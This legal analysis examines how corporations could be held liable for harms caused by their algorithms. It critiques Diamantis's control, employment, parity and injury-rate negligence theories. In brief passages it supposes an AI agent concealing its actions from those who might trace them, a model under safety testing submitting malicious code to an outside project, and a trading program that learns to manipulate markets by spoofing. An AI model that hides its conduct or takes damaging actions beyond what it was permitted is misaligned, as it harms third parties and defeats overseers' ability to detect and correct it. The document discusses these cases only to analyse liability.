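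Counting powers also encourages companies to give up ways of stopping or correcting an algorithm, since each one is evidence of control that could make them liable. Diamantis partly answers this in his discussion of Ventra Ionia, where he says that an employee who authorised a robot without these safeguards would be at fault. But the victim would then have to look for a careless employee again, which the new test was supposed to make unnecessary. Courts would do better to consider both the powers a company had and those it could reasonably have kept.

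Diamantis accepts that the test is of little help when no company controls an algorithm. He assumes that a corporation stands behind every significant algorithm, and treats programs that no one controls or benefits from as a problem for the future. If such programs arrive, he says, legal personhood for algorithms may no longer seem so far-fetched.

A developer can also lose control of its system gradually. If it publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained system, and the developer cannot shut down, modify or override other people's copies. Someone running a copy at home can do all three but may have no money to pay a victim.

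A different approach is to build AI agents that obey the law themselves. Its supporters point out that liability deters a company only from harms that somebody can detect and trace to it, and a capable agent might serve its owner best by hiding what it did. A human employee also has personal reasons to refuse an illegal order, such as fear of prison, which an AI agent lacks.

These are good reasons not to rely on liability alone, but we would still need liability even with law-abiding agents. Someone has to pay for designing them, and for the damage when the design fails. Diamantis's precautions include software that checks an algorithm's compliance while it runs, and a company that expects to pay for violations has more reason to install it.

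### Algorithms as employees

Diamantis modelled his 2021 test on employment law, but he didn't call algorithms employees until *Employed Algorithms*, which Duke Law School dates to 2022 and the University of Iowa to January 2023. In that paper, an algorithm is employed if a corporation has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. Diamantis argues that if an employed algorithm causes civil or criminal harm, the corporation should be liable "just as if the algorithm were a human ...". The algorithm doesn't need a contract or wages, because he defines employment by how the relationship works.

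The two conditions have hardly changed since 2021, but meeting them now has larger consequences. Under the 2021 version, a court that found both conditions met would have established only that the corporation had acted. Calling an algorithm an employee also lets plaintiffs and prosecutors use the rules on liability for employees, which lawyers and judges already know how to apply.

Holding a corporation liable for an algorithm's harm just as if an employee had done it may also bring back the overbreadth that Diamantis had criticised in respondeat superior. In 2021 he called respondeat superior "a very poor measure of corporate fault" and answered the worry about overbreadth by saying that his account dealt only with acts, so a claimant would still have to prove the corporation's fault separately. This approach seems to remove that requirement. Suppose a bank tests its lending program carefully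 and the program still learns to reject Black applicants. Under respondeat superior, a bank generally can't escape liability for a loan officer's discrimination by showing that it trained him well, so careful testing might not help it here either.

This would be less unfair for algorithms than for people. A loan officer can hide his prejudice and deliberately get around the bank's controls, but the bank can test a lending program on thousands of invented applications before it handles a real one. A court would still have to decide what fault means when a program has no guilty mind. Diamantis (2025) addresses that question for negligence in *Reasonable AI*.

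### What a good rule should achieve

In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) asks what any rule of this kind should achieve. The law usually begins with what sort of thing caused the harm. If a typhoon wrecks a house, the victim bears the loss, and if a person wrecks it, that person may have to pay. Algorithms fit neither case, because they are "trainable artifacts with 'off' switches" rather than people. But a person or company is usually behind the algorithm, and the difficulty is finding a good rule for holding that third party liable.

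Diamantis judges models of vicarious liability by several criteria. A model should lead to good outcomes, with efficient incentives for developers and users and a just result for victims. It should have a realistic chance of adoption. It should also promote programming values such as explainability, meaning that people can find out why a system did what it did. He concludes that most available models fail, and he draws lessons for a better one from their shortcomings.

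His own test does well on adoption, because judges would be extending a rule they made themselves. It should also lead to good outcomes when one company has all the powers, as Uber did, but is less likely to when companies share control or give it up. It is weakest on explainability, because a company would have to answer for an algorithm whether or not anyone could explain it. That helps victims, but it gives the company only an indirect reason to make the system easier to understand, which is to avoid paying for the same mistake twice. Huberman's rule for deployers has the same weakness.

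### A model under test by a public body

The test would be hard to apply to the following hypothetical, which is not Diamantis's. Suppose a company designs an AI model and a government body runs it in a safety test. During the test, the model submits malicious code to an outside software project, and the code does damage.

The company designed the model and can modify it. The government body is running the model, so it can stop the test or override the model's actions. The company earns money from its models and can use outside testers' findings to improve them. The government body is not a corporation, and the safety information it gains benefits the public but is not a profit. A claim against the company would depend on whether designing a model and being able to modify it amount to substantial control while someone else is running it.

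## How a corporation can be at fault for what its algorithm did

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, and a court attributes the robot's act to the company that runs it. If the law required nothing more, the company would have to pay no matter how safe its robot was. That would be strict liability, which US tort law mostly reserves for abnormally dangerous activities, animals and defective products. Diamantis notes in the 2021 article that it is a disfavoured exception in criminal law. He rejects strict liability for AI, so he has to explain how a corporation can be at fault when nobody who works for it is.

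Diamantis's explanation for wrongs that require intent or knowledge dates from 2020, a year before his test for acts. His explanation for negligence came later.

### Treating software as part of a company's mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, whose memory is failing and who writes down whatever he needs to know in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument covers only records like this one, which Otto always has with him, can consult easily and trusts. It does not cover an encyclopedia in a library he never visits.

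In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis (2020) adapts this idea to companies. He takes the mind to include any system that sufficiently assists thought, for example by helping with recall or improving decisions. If a calculator can be part of a person's mind, a company's databases and decision-making software can be part of the company's. He concludes that the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and as intending what its automated systems decide.

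The word "sometimes" matters because ordinary trades could become insider trading if a bank counted as knowing everything on its servers. A bank that advises on a merger has secret files about it, while its traders in another department keep trading shares. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule protects the bank if the people who made the trade did not know the secret and the bank had reasonable policies to keep it from them. The comparison with Otto suggests a similar line for software. A trading program that reads the merger files uses them as Otto uses his notebook, so the bank should count as knowing their contents. If the program cannot open the files, they are more like the encyclopedia.

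Many philosophers reject Clark and Chalmers's argument, saying that a tool can help someone think without being part of the thinker. Diamantis relies on the argument less than his title suggests, because a corporation's mind is a legal construction and a court can decide what to include in it for practical reasons.

### Inferring intent from a pattern

A court also needs a way to find out what a company intended. In *The Body Corporate*, Diamantis observes that thoughts are hidden and people can only infer them from circumstantial evidence. Jurors do this whenever they decide whether a defendant meant to hurt someone. In his 2016 article *Corporate Criminal Minds*, he had already proposed that jurors judge a company the same way, looking at the company as a whole instead of searching for one guilty employee.

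The 2020 article extends this method to algorithms. Jurors would infer a culpable mental state from a pattern of injurious conduct, whether people or software produced it. Diamantis calls the underlying principle legal parity in the 2019 blog post. If a company uses algorithms to fill employees' roles, the law should treat it as having the mental state of a company whose employees behaved the same way. Companies would then have no legal reason to rush into automation.

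Spoofing, a form of market manipulation, shows how parity would work. It means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it is filled, which is illegal in US futures markets. Suppose a firm's program has contracts to sell, and the price is about $100 each. It posts very large orders to buy at $99.90. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their bids to $100.20. The program sells to them and then cancels its buy orders.

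The firm gave the program only the goal of maximising profit, and the program found this trick by trial and error. Diamantis cites a 2015 study by Enrique Martínez-Miranda and colleagues that modelled this kind of manipulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The case fails under respondeat superior because no employee intended to cancel anything.

Prosecutors already use patterns to prove intent when a human is behind the program. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the spoofing conviction of Michael Coscia, who had commissioned software to place and cancel large orders. The court relied on his programmer's testimony about what Coscia had asked for and on Coscia's trading record. On one exchange, other traders had accepted about 36 percent of his small orders but fewer than 0.1 percent of his large ones. A self-taught program has no programmer to testify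 about such a request, but it can produce the same trading pattern. Parity would let jurors conclude from that pattern that the firm intended to cancel the orders.

Cancellations alone would not be enough, because honest high-speed traders cancel most of their orders as prices move. Prosecutors would have to show that the program withdrew its large orders when its own small sale went through, not when new information reached the market. They could also run a saved copy of the program in a simulated market to see whether it ever left a large order in place when someone was about to accept it. They could not rerun a human trader's decisions this way. But the test works only if the firm has kept the version that made the trades, because a learning program may have changed since then.

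Parity would not help the customers of the two sellers whose programs learned to match prices. Human managers who watch a competitor's prices and match them, without any agreement, do not violate the US ban on price-fixing agreements. If the law treats sellers that use software the same way, they are not liable either. By Diamantis's definition, this harm is not in the accountability gap, because no one would be liable if humans had done it. A theory of the corporate mind could not protect these customers without a change in antitrust law.

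### Whether inferred intent deserves punishment

When jurors infer a human trader's intent from his orders, they treat the orders as evidence of what he was thinking. He can testify that he meant to trade and changed his mind, and they may believe him. A program may have had no plan when it placed an order, and may only have responded to the state of the market in whatever way earned the most during training. If so, its orders are not evidence of any thought, and the firm cannot rebut the inference by explaining that there was a different intention behind them.

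Diamantis could reply that the law always has to construct a corporation's intent from something, because a corporation has no private thoughts. But respondeat superior at least constructs it from the intent of a real person. Jurors would probably find his method natural. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), which compares how people blame humans, companies and AI systems, cites research in which people attributed mental attitudes to machines as readily as to humans. But it leaves open whether such judgments are correct, and a habit of talking about machines as if they had purposes is a weak basis for a conviction.

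It would be fairer to base criminal guilt on what the firm did once it could see the pattern. If the firm's monitoring catches the program after one morning of spoofing, the firm should give back the profit, but it has done little to deserve condemnation. If the program spoofs for months while managers enjoy the profits and never look at the cancelled orders, a conviction seems justified even if no manager knew about any particular trade.

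### Objective standards and measured knowledge

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, doubt that the law should look for an AI system's actual intent. They argue that the law requires proof of what people actually intended mainly to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring innocent conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the Supreme Court held that the state cannot convict someone of making threats unless that person understood their effect, because people might otherwise censor their own lawful speech. These reasons don't apply to software, which has no liberty to protect and does not hold back out of fear.

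Ayres and Balkin would let courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where the law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a politician, a court would ask whether its developer had taken reasonable precautions, such as testing, filters and warnings. They also say that, in general, nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI.

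A court would ask whether the trading firm had tested the program for manipulative strategies and monitored the program's orders. A December 2023 Senate bill, which Ayres and Balkin cite, took a similar approach. It would have removed the need to prove intent for securities violations involving AI, unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

This approach is easier to apply than parity, and companies can see how to avoid liability. It is also more lenient toward a careful firm, which parity might hold liable for a program's spoofing despite its precautions. But it is harsher on a careless firm, which would be liable for carelessness alone, whereas a human trader must have intended to cancel. That seems acceptable in a civil case. In a criminal case, it would mean convicting a company of an intentional offence for being careless, and the argument about liberty is weaker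 there because the people who run the company do respond to the threat of prosecution.

Other scholars have tried to make corporate mental states measurable. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, gives each method a company could use to establish a fact a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *e*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *e* is the method's total error rate, *T* is the time or other resources it takes, and *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context. A company has actual knowledge if it has used a method whose score passes a high threshold. It has constructive knowledge, meaning it ought to have known, if a good enough method was available but the company did not use it.

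In one of Perrier's examples, an energy company checks every day for signs of collusion between its trading algorithm and a competitor's. The check takes ten minutes and is 99 percent accurate. It scores about 0.85 with a reference time of one hour and 0.33 with a reference time of five minutes. If the threshold were 0.8, the company would have knowledge in the first case but not in the second, although nothing about the company had changed. Whoever sets the numbers therefore makes the hardest decision, which is how easy a fact must be to find.

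The score is also not the probability that a particular finding is true. If collusion happens on one day in a thousand, a check that is right 99 percent of the time on both honest and collusive days will produce about ten false alarms for every day of collusion it catches.

Perrier's proposal is more useful for spotting deliberate ignorance. If the trading firm could have checked its cancelled orders in ten minutes and chose not to, that choice is better evidence of blame than the orders themselves.

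Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use observable features of the AI system as proxies: its pursuit of goals for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety features for care. An investigator of the trading program might ask whether its training rewarded profit without penalising fake orders, and whether anything in the system blocked them. Mukherjee and Chang then map the causal links between developers, users and others to see whose choices shaped the system. This could uncover hidden fault, but it would find little blame if everyone's choices were reasonable, which is the situation Diamantis set out to address.

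### Negligence as a rate of injury

To find negligence, a court needs a standard of comparison. As Lawfare explains, a jury usually decides what a reasonably prudent person would have done. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis argues that this standard is too low for AI, which can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing an algorithm only with other algorithms is often impossible because there are too few of them.

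He therefore combines the two groups. An algorithm is negligent if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same type of conduct. The following example uses invented figures for an algorithm that causes 0.7 injuries per million miles.

| | Human drivers | AI drivers | Combined injuries per million miles | Algorithm at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 90 million miles, 90 injuries | 10 million miles, 5 injuries | 0.95 | Passes |
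| Later period | 10 million miles, 10 injuries | 90 million miles, 45 injuries | 0.55 | Fails |

The benchmark falls only because AI drivers, which have half the injury rate of human drivers, now cover most of the miles, not because either group has become safer. Diamantis sees an advantage in the standard becoming stricter for AI as algorithms improve and spread. He also says the standard would encourage companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and no others.

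These two advantages can conflict. In the later period, if the algorithm replaces human drivers for a million miles, it prevents 0.3 injuries on average. If it replaces typical AI drivers for the same distance, it causes 0.2 more. Whether the algorithm makes people safer depends on which drivers it replaces, but it is negligent under the standard either way.

For now, the combined benchmark would be almost the same as the human one that Diamantis considers too low, because humans still drive nearly all the miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, while the robotaxi company Waymo has driven just over 220 million driverless miles in total, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*. *Ten Times Safer* also cites Waymo's own figures, which show 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have, so Waymo's rate of serious injury could rise more than tenfold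 before it reached the human benchmark.

Including the defendant's own miles in the "all actors" benchmark cannot change the result, even if its fleet is large. If its injury rate is higher than everyone else's, including its miles moves the average closer to its rate but never past it. The comparison fails only when nobody else does the activity, because the defendant would then be compared with itself.

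Differences in driving conditions are a bigger problem. A robotaxi with 0.7 injuries per million miles may beat a national average of 0.95 because it drives only on wide, dry city streets. If human drivers cause 0.5 on those streets, the robotaxi has made the streets more dangerous. A court could compare it only with drivers on similar streets, but a narrower comparison has less data to draw on.

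With little data, the result may be mostly luck. An algorithm that has caused seven injuries in 10 million miles has an observed rate of 0.7 per million miles, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4, a range that includes both benchmarks in the table. Deaths are even rarer. In a 2016 study cited in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it was as safe as human drivers. If victims had to prove that the algorithm was worse than the benchmark, new systems would often escape liability because they were new.

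### Victims of a safer-than-average system

In a June 2024 interview, Diamantis agreed that a company would escape liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, as long as the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*).

Under negligence law, someone who has driven safely for thirty years and then carelessly runs a red light is liable for the resulting crash. If she was driving a taxi for her employer, the employer is liable too. But under Diamantis's standard, a taxi company whose software ran the same red light would owe nothing if the software had a good enough record. The standard therefore abandons the parity he argued for in 2019 and departs from *Employed Algorithms*, where he treats algorithms like employees.

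He could defend the difference as a reward for safety, because only companies with better-than-average systems would benefit. A statistical standard also avoids a problem that Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes, in which every crash becomes proof that the system should have been more careful. But victims' families would still bear the losses while everyone else benefited from safer roads, and Diamantis himself called that kind of result unfair.

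A low average injury rate can also hide a defect that the company should have fixed. Federal investigators found that Uber's test car was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, as Elaine Herzberg was doing. Ordinary negligence law would treat that omission as possible evidence of carelessness. Under the statistical standard, the omission would not matter as long as the cars had injured few enough people overall. Courts could avoid this by treating the injury rate as evidence of reasonable care while still letting victims prove that the company had neglected a particular danger.

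### Harms that nobody can count

Miles driven are easy to count, but many activities have no obvious unit. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself could be judged per conversation, per user or per hour, and it is unclear which humans engage in "the same type of conduct". Other harms may happen only once. If someone uses an AI model to help cause a disaster, there is no rate to compare, and waiting for one would mean allowing more of the disasters the law is meant to prevent.

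Ordinary negligence can handle such cases better because it examines the precautions people took. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends it, with qualifications, for companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind many AI products. A victim may still lose if the court finds the harm unforeseeable. LawAI's *foreseeing the unforeseeable* proposes relaxing the foreseeability requirement, arguing that developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over being able to understand and predict their systems' behaviour.

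### One theory or two

Diamantis judges both a company's intent and its negligence by its algorithm's conduct, without looking for a guilty employee or a mind inside the software. Intent requires a pattern of conduct that shows what the algorithm's actions were aimed at, whereas negligence depends only on the number of injuries.

A court could not safely use the negligence standard for every wrong. Suppose lenders on average reject qualified Black applicants 10 percent more often than equally qualified white ones, and a bank's algorithm does so 9 percent more often. A court that compared the bank with the average would find it reasonable and accept the industry's discrimination as normal. It would do better to ask whether the bank's pattern would show a purpose to discriminate if human loan officers had produced it. Even that may be hard to answer, because the algorithm may be relying on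 income or credit history, which a lender can have a legitimate reason to consider.

The parity account therefore works best for fraud, manipulation and intentional discrimination, while the injury-rate account works best for common accidents. Recklessness falls between intentional wrongs and accidents because it requires awareness of a risk but not a purpose to cause harm. Perrier's example is a medical device maker whose reliable monitoring system reports twice the permitted failure rate. Perrier would call the company reckless if it did nothing, even if competing devices failed more often.
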